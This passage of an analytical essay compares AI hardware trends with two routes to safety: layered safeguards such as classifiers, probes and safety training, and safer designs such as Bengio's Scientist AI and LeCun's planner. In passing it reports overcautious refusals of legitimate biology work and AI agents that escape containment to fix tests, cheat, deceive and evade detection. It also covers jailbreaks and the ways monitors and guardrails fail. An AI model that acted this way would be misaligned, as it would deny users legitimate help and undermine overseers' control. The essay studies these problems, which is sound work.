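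Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, went further and built a chip for a single model. Its chips hold the model's weights in the transistors instead of fetching them from separate memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The first, the HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at over 17,000 tokens a second for each user, by Taalas's measurement. At that rate, it generates a page of text in a few hundredths of a second. In February 2026 the company claimed 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

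A customer who wants a different model needs a different chip. Users can adjust the HC1 only slightly, by changing how much text it takes in or by adding small sets of extra weights (CNX Software, 2026). But Taalas claims, according to CBINEWS, that a new model changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and that preparing the new design for manufacture takes about two months. An entirely new architecture might well require deeper changes. The HC1 also illustrates Hooker's point that specialised hardware serves an older generation of models, since Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, about 19 months before the chip's launch.

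Nvidia's rival AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine its technology with AMD's GPUs. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which is conditional, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models, as 권 (2026) reported in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*.

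These chips make switching more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Etched estimated in 2024 that a custom chip costs $50 million to $100 million to develop. A company that spends $10 billion on running a model would recover that with a saving of 1%. The same sum would pay for a chip designed for a rival architecture, and Etched said it would build one if a rival won. A company that switched would still have to wait a year or more for new hardware, and its old chips would lose their value. Since Sohu and the HC1 only run finished models, researchers would keep training and testing new designs on flexible processors. A better design could still emerge, but it would have to beat an old one that custom chips had made cheaper to run.

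The HC1 also tests Cannell's forecast. It stores weights where the computation happens, which makes the hardware brain-like in one strict sense, and its claimed gain is the kind he predicted. But the main weights can never change, so the chip can't learn as a brain does, and it runs an ordinary transformer. Hardware can apparently become more like the brain even if the network running on it doesn't.

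### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Hooker thinks neural networks may not be the only way forward. Steven Byrnes goes further and is convinced that language models will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at practically everything. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that someone will discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. He uses "brain-like" strictly, so being a large network that learns from data is not enough, and he thinks language models belong to the wrong class of algorithm.

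Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks that all of them run more or less the same learning algorithm, and that they contain no knowledge at birth. The genome is too small to contain a complicated design, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain that evolved on the savannah learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but the simulations based on them are only toy models.

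He expects the new algorithm to need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming GPU could run a human-level system at human speed, and could also train it from scratch with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Once the approach shows any real promise, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He tentatively puts AGI 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, the similarity between the models that leading companies build today is almost no evidence about the final design.

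Byrnes and Cannell largely agree on how the brain learns. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes shares Cannell's belief that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus are general learning systems that acquire skills in language, physics and social life during a person's lifetime. He rejects the view that evolution gave people a separate module for each. Both also think that a few crude inborn circuits help the brain attach its drives to the right learned concepts.

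Byrnes and Cannell disagree about the drives themselves. Byrnes thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small, specialised mechanisms. For example, people seem to find certain landscapes attractive, such as savannah with trees and water. Cannell explains such tastes by curiosity, because a varied view provides information. Byrnes suspects they come from a simple inborn visual test that once steered animals towards safe places. Trial and error would work poorly for this, because an animal in the wrong habitat may die before it learns anything. He imagines a test cruder than a tree detector, and notes that the inborn human face detector seems to respond to little more than three dark blobs in a triangle.

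Cannell and Byrnes have a similar disagreement over empowerment. Cannell thinks that infants seek control over whatever matters in their surroundings, and that they come to want social status because other people's beliefs matter. Byrnes replies that no infant could work out which actions will increase its power. He thinks evolution supplied substitutes, such as a fear of heights and a drive for status, which usually increase power but can fail to do so in a new environment. Their views are closer than they seem, since Cannell accepted Byrnes's guess that a full description of human drives would take thousands of lines of code.

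Cannell and Byrnes disagree much more about the future of AI. Cannell sees current deep learning as an early version of the brain's design, and he estimated that storing a brain-sized network takes about 1,000 GPUs. Byrnes sees deep learning as a detour and expects to need one GPU. But he also predicts convergence, because he imagines a single AGI design that can learn any job, as the human brain does, and is so cheap that it quickly displaces its competitors. If he is right, today's design isn't final, but developers will have little freedom to choose the next one.

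It gives them no reason to expect a safer one, either. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would be more prone to scheming and deception than language models. He worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers who want to replace them, many of whom describe their work with reassuring words like "robustness" and "controllability".

Critics ask why nobody has found this algorithm already, given decades of work and billions of dollars. Byrnes admits that very profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. He also points out that researchers were confused about causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what, for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

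Byrnes's low estimate of the hardware needed makes the critics' question harder to answer. If one gaming GPU is enough, tens of thousands of people have been able to try, and each failed attempt counts for more than if the experiment required a data centre. The cortex proves that some algorithm can learn what people learn, but not that the algorithm is easy to find or efficient to run on a GPU. Byrnes's test of AGI is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Language models have improved quickly since he set it. Each advance makes his claim that language models will never pass the test somewhat less likely, though even the day-long tasks they now finish are far short of building a company.

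### Drexler and an economy of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be one general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, based on how people develop AI. They pick a task, gather data, train a system, test it and put it to use. AI can gradually take over each of these steps, so progress can speed up enormously without any single system rewriting itself.

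Drexler argued that this process delivers services, each of which performs a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and another suggest plans for people to choose from. Some services would develop new ones, so the whole collection could do anything a general agent could, including learning new jobs, although no part of it would have broad, long-term goals of its own. Since customers want particular tasks done, they would have no strong reason to pay for a general agent with such goals.

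Drexler thought this arrangement would give developers many ways to keep AI under control. They could limit what each service knows, check one system's work with another and leave important decisions to people. He did not think it was automatically safe, because people could misuse the services or deliberately use them to build a dangerous agent.

General models have since taken over many tasks that he might have expected separate systems to perform. A single language model now translates, summarises and helps with programming, which once required different products. Training on a wide range of text helps with each of these tasks. Operators also save money by serving many requests together, so to compete on cost, a specialised model has to be much smaller than a general one or attract many users of its own. Customers also buy agents that complete whole projects. Gwern Branwen, an independent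 writer, predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), partly because people who must approve every step slow the work down.

Drexler's model survives in a modified form, because a general model need not act as one general agent. Companies run many copies of the same model on separate jobs, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and many of those jobs are as narrow as the services he described. Some specialised systems have also lasted. Etched's list of what Sohu could not run included AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the models that choose advertisements on Instagram, but Etched also noted that image generators and self-driving cars had switched to transformers. Products can evidently remain specialised while the networks inside them grow more alike. Chips such as the HC1, which run one unchanging model, could reinforce that pattern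 because they make most sense for a narrow job that millions of people need done.

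## The case for fitting safety to whatever design wins

Safety researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing whether today's networks will remain the leading design. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that they should learn to align AI built with known techniques, because developers might create advanced AI by scaling those techniques up. He called such AI "prosaic", meaning that it could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

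### Prosaic alignment

This argument relies on much weaker assumptions than Cannell's. Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was "greater than 10%". His main evidence was that, over 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of thought. He added that if powerful AI arrived soon, it would be more likely to come from existing methods, and that safety research would matter most in that case. A new design would probably reuse many of the same techniques and share their problems.

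Christiano also estimated how much researchers lose by not knowing the final architecture. Suppose the right safety method depends entirely on the design, and researchers start with the likeliest one, which has probability p. On average, this early work achieves p times what it would have if they had known the design, so knowing it would make them at most 1/p times as effective. If the likeliest design has a one-in-four chance, the factor is four. Christiano thought there were relatively few large-scale architectural choices, which would keep the factor small. He conceded that an unlucky researcher could achieve far less than the average, and a commenter pointed out that a group would reduce this risk by working on several designs. The estimate won't persuade anyone who, like Byrnes, gives the current favourite almost no chance.

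In 2018 Christiano described how such work might proceed. He imagined a powerful system that searches through possible actions, predicts what it would observe after each one, and picks the sequence that people would rate most highly. He identified two ways it could fail. The system might learn to make results look good to the raters when they aren't, or the network might acquire goals that earn high ratings in training but lead to different behaviour later. The research task was to find a variant that avoids both failures and is nearly as capable. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the similar challenge of finding concrete work that researchers can do now to prevent catastrophes in a world AI has already transformed.

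Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had strong evidence for this, and that impossibility is very hard to prove. If these researchers were right, he wanted to know early, because developers would then have a reason to coordinate or to try a different kind of AI.

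### The competitiveness requirement

Christiano wanted safe AI systems that were as capable and efficient as the best ones anybody could build. Merely avoiding unsafe AI is easy, he wrote in 2017, because anyone can "build a spreadsheet instead". The cost of safety could grow, as long as it approached zero as a share of the system's cost. For example, a developer might spend $1 million on aligning a $10 million system and $10 million on aligning a $1 billion one, which would reduce the share from 10% to 1%.

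This standard counts against architecture-level constraints, since Christiano did not want a safety method to restrict developers' choice of techniques. He argued that a proposal that forbids a technique clearly isn't competitive in general, and that it is hard to predict how much less competitive it will be. A developer also can't adopt a proposal alone if it makes systems less efficient, because whoever accepts the most risk will then build the most efficient systems. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency, but thought that each further loss would make agreement harder, particularly between countries.

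Critics have called the standard too demanding. Researchers could spend years looking for a method that works in the worst case and keeps AI systems almost fully competitive, when a less perfect method would have prevented any catastrophe. Even if the disadvantage of restricting a design is unpredictable, as Christiano argues, it may turn out to be small, and researchers can measure it by building the restricted design.

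### Why advice may lose to action

Some people have proposed making AI safer by letting it advise but not act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen calls such an AI a "tool" and an AI that acts an "agent". A navigation app that suggests routes is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. He argues that tools will lose to agents for an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also want results more than advice on how to get them. Gwern accepts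 that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to remain. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the same reason for companies now building agents: "it makes business sense".

This half of the argument is convincing for routine work. But by the same arithmetic, if approvals take up 2% of the time, removing them makes the process only about 2% faster. A company could therefore keep a person in charge of rare, expensive decisions without losing much time.

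The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs about 1,000 random examples to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line. If it can choose its examples, it needs about ten, because it can test the middle, discard half the line and repeat. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

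Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always choose only to give advice, and that it does better whenever action helps. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which is a large part of what safety researchers are trying to achieve. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of its input to focus on, and a system can make choices like that without having permission to send an email or move money. The technical half of his argument therefore supports letting systems experiment during training more than it supports giving them wide powers afterwards. Some critics also think that most of a system's intelligence will still come from learning to predict fixed data, with action added on top, a description that fits large language models fairly well.

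The economic half of the argument is stronger and matters most here. If customers keep choosing agents, somebody has to make agents safe, even though some researchers still hope to build capable AI that doesn't act as an agent.

### How the layers work

Layered safety starts from a finished network. In safety training, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals and adjusts the weights to make those refusals more likely. The developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a grader (often another language model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

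Developers can use written principles to set what the grader rewards or to help a model generate training examples. Anthropic calls its list a constitution. One such list allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain banned chemicals. Anthropic also uses this list to train classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check conversations. A classifier reads the user's request and then the reply as the main model produces it, and stops the reply if the estimated chance of harm passes a threshold. In monitoring, which covers longer stretches of work, a program or a person reviews what an agent did and, where possible, its chain of thought.

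Safety training changes the model's weights, while the other safeguards operate outside the network. None of them requires a particular architecture, so a developer can add them to almost any model and revise them after release.

### What classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its classifiers, which mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version needed 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

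*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced that overhead. The first generation checked requests and replies separately, so it could miss harm that was obvious only from reading both. Anthropic replaced it with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, which was safer but used 50% more computation. It then added a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main network's internal numbers.

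For each token, the probe computes p = σ(w·ψ + b), where ψ is the list of numbers the network's layers have just produced, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a network with 27 billion weights. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations and must also fetch those weights from memory. The probe also comes close to meeting Christiano's standard, because doubling the width of a network's layers doubles the probe's computation but roughly quadruples the network's.

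Anthropic tested each system by paying people to attack it. A weakness counted as serious if it let them get detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Extra computation (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
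| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds roughly 1%. The fall in cost is therefore large and believable, but the gain in protection is less certain because the last row rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% from the original 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first-generation system, which refused 0.073% of traffic.

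Safeguards can also affect some users much more than an average over all traffic would suggest. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported the company's statement that the model's safeguards as a whole were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The effect was much larger for scientists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* from DeepLearning.AI reported that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%. In a test of agents, by contrast, the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0% of all tasks, including those that the safeguards diverted to an older model.

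Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users when the restriction applied. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Developers can adjust such filters quickly. In August Anthropic changed the biology classifiers and said this cut diversions to the weaker model by 85%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Requests for specialised biology research and drug development remained restricted. A developer who had built an overcautious rule into the architecture would probably have needed to train a new network to loosen it.

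### What safety training costs

Safety training changes the same weights that a model uses to reason, so it can make the reasoning worse. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step. Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of maths and science, and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 test questions. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

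When the examples contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average reasoning score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it learned to reason step by step. Examples with long reasoning lowered the reasoning score less, to 56.3%, but only reduced harmful answers to 30.8%. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but a halved average is hard to attribute to chance.

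Safety training seems to weaken reasoning partly because the training examples are in another model's words. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight model that averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Ordinary safety training cut this to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on which of three sets of examples they used. When the model rephrased each set in its own style before training on it, the averages were between 42.3% and 48.7%. Rephrasing raised the average by 30 percentage points with one set, but by only 3 with the set that had done the least damage. The models trained on rephrased examples still averaged at least 96% safe replies on three of the four safety tests. On the fourth, one of them gave harmful answers to 39.9% of the questions, almost exactly the same share as after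 training on the original wording.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to prevent the damage during training. At each step, their program calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. In a network with only two weights, suppose reasoning calls for the change (1, 0) and safety for (−2, 3). The program removes the −2 and applies (0, 3) along with the reasoning change. In general, if g_s is the safety change and g_r is the reasoning change, the corrected safety change is g_s − min(0, g_s·g_r)/‖g_r‖² × g_r.

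The method worked well on the tests that Sun and colleagues chose. A 14-billion-weight model's safety score rose from 65.8% to 94.3%, while its average for maths, coding and knowledge went from 73.4% to 73.8%. When they trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slipped from 86.6% to 85.3%. However, their 7-billion-weight model's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 4.7% to 22.3% on tests of harmless questions, many of which resemble harmful ones. Without extra training on harmless questions, the rate was 47.7%.

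The correction protects only the abilities that the developer includes in training, so others can still decline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concluded that earlier remedies had reduced but not fully removed the loss of general ability. In the newest work, the loss of reasoning is small, and the main drawback is now that the model turns away too many legitimate users.

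### What the layers miss

Safety training that needs little data may also be shallow. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to get a model to start refusing harmful requests, and they suggest that the training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. This helps explain why so few examples can be enough. It also suggests that the training changes when a model refuses but leaves most of its other behaviour unchanged.

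Later training can undo safety training even if nobody intends it to. The 32-billion-weight model that Huang and colleagues tested was built from an ordinary chat model that gave harmful answers to 16.7% of their questions. Training in maths and other reasoning raised that to 60.4%, and two other reasoning models built from the same chat model gave harmful answers to 50.7% and 29.5%. A company that controls its model can repeat the safety training and retest the model after every change. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because other people can then train the model further and run it without classifiers.

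Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid programme defeated the two-stage version of the classifiers across its whole range of dangerous questions, although this took considerable effort. The classifiers also look for particular subjects, such as weapons, and a system can misbehave without touching on any of them.

Agents make this gap more serious. All the safety scores above come from replies to harmful requests, but an agent may complete an innocent task in a bad way. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a safety-trained model from 2024 that escaped its test environment to repair a broken test. No user had asked for anything harmful, so a filter for dangerous requests would have had nothing to block. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, but it resembles the problem Christiano described, in which training rewards a good result without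 controlling how the system gets it. Monitoring an agent's actions addresses this more directly than refusal training does, although the monitor has to recognise a bad step among many ordinary ones.

### A small tax for everyone

Advocates of layered safety can accept these limits and still argue that widespread protection matters more than strong protection. Suppose ten developers each create the same amount of risk. If all ten adopt a nearly free measure that removes 30% of the risk from each system, total risk falls by 30%. A safer architecture removes 90%, but it performs so much worse that only two developers adopt it, and total risk falls by 18%. Competition would then widen the gap, because those two would lose customers to the other eight.

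The conclusion depends on how much risk the cheap measure removes. If it removed only 10%, the safer architecture would do more good even if only two developers used it. A shared safeguard can also fail everywhere at once, because anyone who finds a way past it can use the same method on all ten developers' systems.

Anthropic's classifiers are good evidence that engineers can reduce a safeguard's overhead without making it weaker. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much the existing layers of safeguards reduce the danger that worried Christiano most, a capable network with the wrong goals. A safeguard with low overhead may also encourage a company to release a system that it would otherwise keep back. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* notes that Fable 5 without its safeguards is as good at hacking as Mythos, a model Anthropic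 decided in April not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic made Fable 5 public because it trusts the filters, so any failure of those filters would expose abilities that the company had considered too dangerous to release.

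## The case for building safety into the design

Safety training and filters act on a network whose goals nobody chose directly. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He wants to replace the kind of system that he thinks produces such behaviour. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, also wants to replace it, but with a very different design. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" would instead require a mathematical guarantee before a system goes into use.

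All these proposals are architecture-level constraints, but they mostly concern the training method and the parts around the network rather than its layers. A developer could accept much of Cannell's forecast about large networks and still adopt one of these proposals.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, blame unwanted goals on two features of current training. A model first learns to imitate text by people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people. They propose an alternative, Scientist AI, which would predict what agents do without being an agent itself.

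*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original plan, divides the work between a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. The 2026 version similarly divides it between an Explainer and a Predictor. Suppose someone asks whether a drug works. The Explainer might propose that the published trial was honest, or that its sponsors hid bad results. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the drug is to work in each case. It might estimate a 70% chance that the trial was honest, with a 90% chance that the drug works if it was and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The overall chance that the drug works is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. People can read the explanations behind the number. For easier questions, the Predictor can answer directly in one pass.

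The training data also differ, in that most text enters as a record that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as facts. For each claim, the Explainer has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations, so the Predictor is trained to estimate what is true as well as what people say. A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off is then evidence about its writer rather than an example for the Predictor to imitate.

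The main safety requirement is consequence invariance, which means training never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. The developer trains the predictor on a fixed dataset, and anything that happens after release can only enter the training data for a later version. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world, which developers use to train many of today's agents.

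Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a number z that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast affects the odds, as a forecast of a bank run might. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of an upward step, minus one half. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing z to 5 would forecast upward steps everywhere below 5, including at both 3 and −3. Consequence invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z), so an upward push at 3 has to come with an equal downward push at −3, and the predictor can't steer towards 5 from every starting value. It could still steer towards zero, because pushing up below zero and equally down above it meets the requirement. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

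### Using the predictor to check an agent

Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act outcompete those that only advise. If so, a system that only predicts would leave much of the market to agents. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop Scientist AI, therefore also wants to use it as a guardrail on companies' agents. Before an agent acts, ordinary software would query the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the action, and would block the action if it raised that probability too much.

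The paper measures the difference in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). If an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. A threshold of 0.5 would block that action but allow one that raised the chance from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by only about 0.4, even though the increase in probability is 50 times as large. The scale makes more sense for rare catastrophes than for harms that are already likely.

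Small risks can also accumulate. If 100 permitted actions each added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm and the effects added up, a 0.1% chance of harm would become about 13%. To address this, Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget that the software could divide among actions. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. For an agent that controls a hospital ventilator, doing nothing could be the most dangerous option, so the designer would have to find another safe default.

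### Whether a predictor could acquire goals anyway

Training searches an enormous range of possible networks for one that predicts well. Critics worry that the network it finds might make its predictions by planning internally and might have acquired goals during training. Such a network could answer honestly almost all the time and lie only when asked whether a particular action was safe.

Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which few networks would give by chance and training never rewards. Their central theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. They group randomly initialised networks by how far their predictions are from the ideal, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

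Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make the same kind of mistake on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors err on any given turn, and the errors are independent, the share that errs on all 10,000 turns is 10^-20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single false belief, such as that constant flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share could then be close to 1%.

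Proving the theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends almost entirely on C and R. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice. They propose training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

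The readable explanations offer some extra protection, because a false answer would need supporting statements that the Predictor also rates as likely. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder to sustain. But a network's internal numbers could still encode beliefs that never appear in an explanation, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they only partly solve this problem. They give good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than in a model trained by reward, but no usable estimate of how many would remain.

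Somebody also has to define the harm. The paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. It argues that the definition affects only the guardrail, never the Predictor's training, and that the Predictor can consider several readings of an ambiguous definition and respond cautiously. This is convincing for a predictor that only answers questions, but less convincing when the guardrail checks a capable agent, because an agent that tries many plans until one passes puts optimisation pressure on the definition.

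The Predictor can also be wrong. The guarantee compares it with the best possible interpretation of its data, so even a Predictor that meets the guarantee would miss any danger that the data don't reveal. The safety case also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main published results are theoretical. The 2026 paper sets out what converting text into labelled statements must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. In one experiment, LawZero researchers altered the internal numbers of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights and found that the models could easily identify which sentence the change had affected. This result bears on whether a model might detect that it is in training,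 but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

The proposal doesn't require a new kind of layer. The Predictor is a neural network, and the Explainer does something similar to a chain of thought. Both could be transformers, which would be brain-like only in the loose sense. The safety claim depends on the data, the training rule and the software around the network.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of the AI's predictions, the alignment tax could be substantial in other ways. Converting trillions of words into labelled statements would be expensive, and weighing several explanations takes more computation than answering in one pass. Developers would also have to give up a training method that has made their agents much more useful.

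### LeCun's planner and its guardrails

LeCun is happy for AI to have goals, as long as people set them explicitly. In a set of slides, LeCun (2023) called the design "objective-driven AI". A perception module summarises the current state of the world, and another module, the actor, proposes a sequence of actions. The world model then predicts the state that would result. A task objective measures how far that state is from completing the task, giving a cost T, and guardrail objectives measure how unsafe the plan is, giving a cost G. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, T + G, and only then acts.

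A home robot fetching coffee, for example, might compare a quick route with a slow one. If the world model predicts that the quick route passes too close to a child, the guardrail cost rises and the robot takes the slow one. The robot makes this choice while it is operating, so its designer can change the task without retraining it. The slides call the guardrails "immutable", meaning the system can't alter them. The cost module, which the slides describe as computing "discomfort", is a counterpart to the brain's inborn drives, so the design is brain-like in a strict sense.

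LeCun says language models can't be made safe in this way because they have no separate objective for a designer to set. They produce each token from learned tendencies, and safety training only shifts those tendencies. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning".

His second argument is that errors accumulate as answers get longer. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his 2023 talk, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the probability that each token is wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models now correct many of their mistakes, and they complete programming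 tasks that take far more than 5,000 tokens.

A related objection is also out of date. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun argued in 2025 that language models use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however hard the question. A model that writes a chain of thought can use more computation for harder questions.

The argument about objectives has held up better, but it doesn't show that developers must replace language models. A developer could let a language model propose plans, have a second model predict the results, and use a fixed rule to reject unsafe plans. This would be close to Bengio's guardrail. LeCun wants a different network mainly because he thinks systems learn too little about the physical world from text. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. It can still use familiar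 layers, and Meta built its early JEPA models with transformers.

### When the guardrail or the world model is wrong

VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun telling Newsweek, about AI systems that are given goals, that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". Critics see this as part of the danger. They say he has worked mostly on accurate prediction and has paid little attention to how hard it is to specify what people value. A robot with a rule against moving its arm near people might satisfy the rule by locking everyone out of the kitchen, and a better planner would find more such loopholes.

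LeCun answers that the guardrails are fixed and apply to every plan before the system acts. This addresses the fear that a system will drift away from its objectives, or that safety training will fail to stick. It doesn't help if an objective was wrong from the start, although people can at least read an explicit objective and correct it.

Safety also depends on how the planner combines the objectives. If it adds the costs, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a safety violation. For example, a plan that lowers the task cost by 10 and raises the guardrail cost by 8 would still lower the total. If the guardrails are strict limits, the planner would have to reject that plan, and sometimes it would find no acceptable plan. The slides describe adding the objectives. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to develop the design, writes of planning "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds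 more like strict limits.

The world model is an equally serious weak point, because the guardrails check only the future it predicts. A search through thousands of plans tends to select ones whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good, so searching harder can make the problem worse. AMI Labs also wants its models to leave out unpredictable details. This saves computation on things like the movement of leaves, but it could also leave out a child running out from behind a parked car, which is unpredictable too. The designer would have to make sure that the model's summary of the world keeps the details the guardrails depend on.

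### AMI Labs' progress

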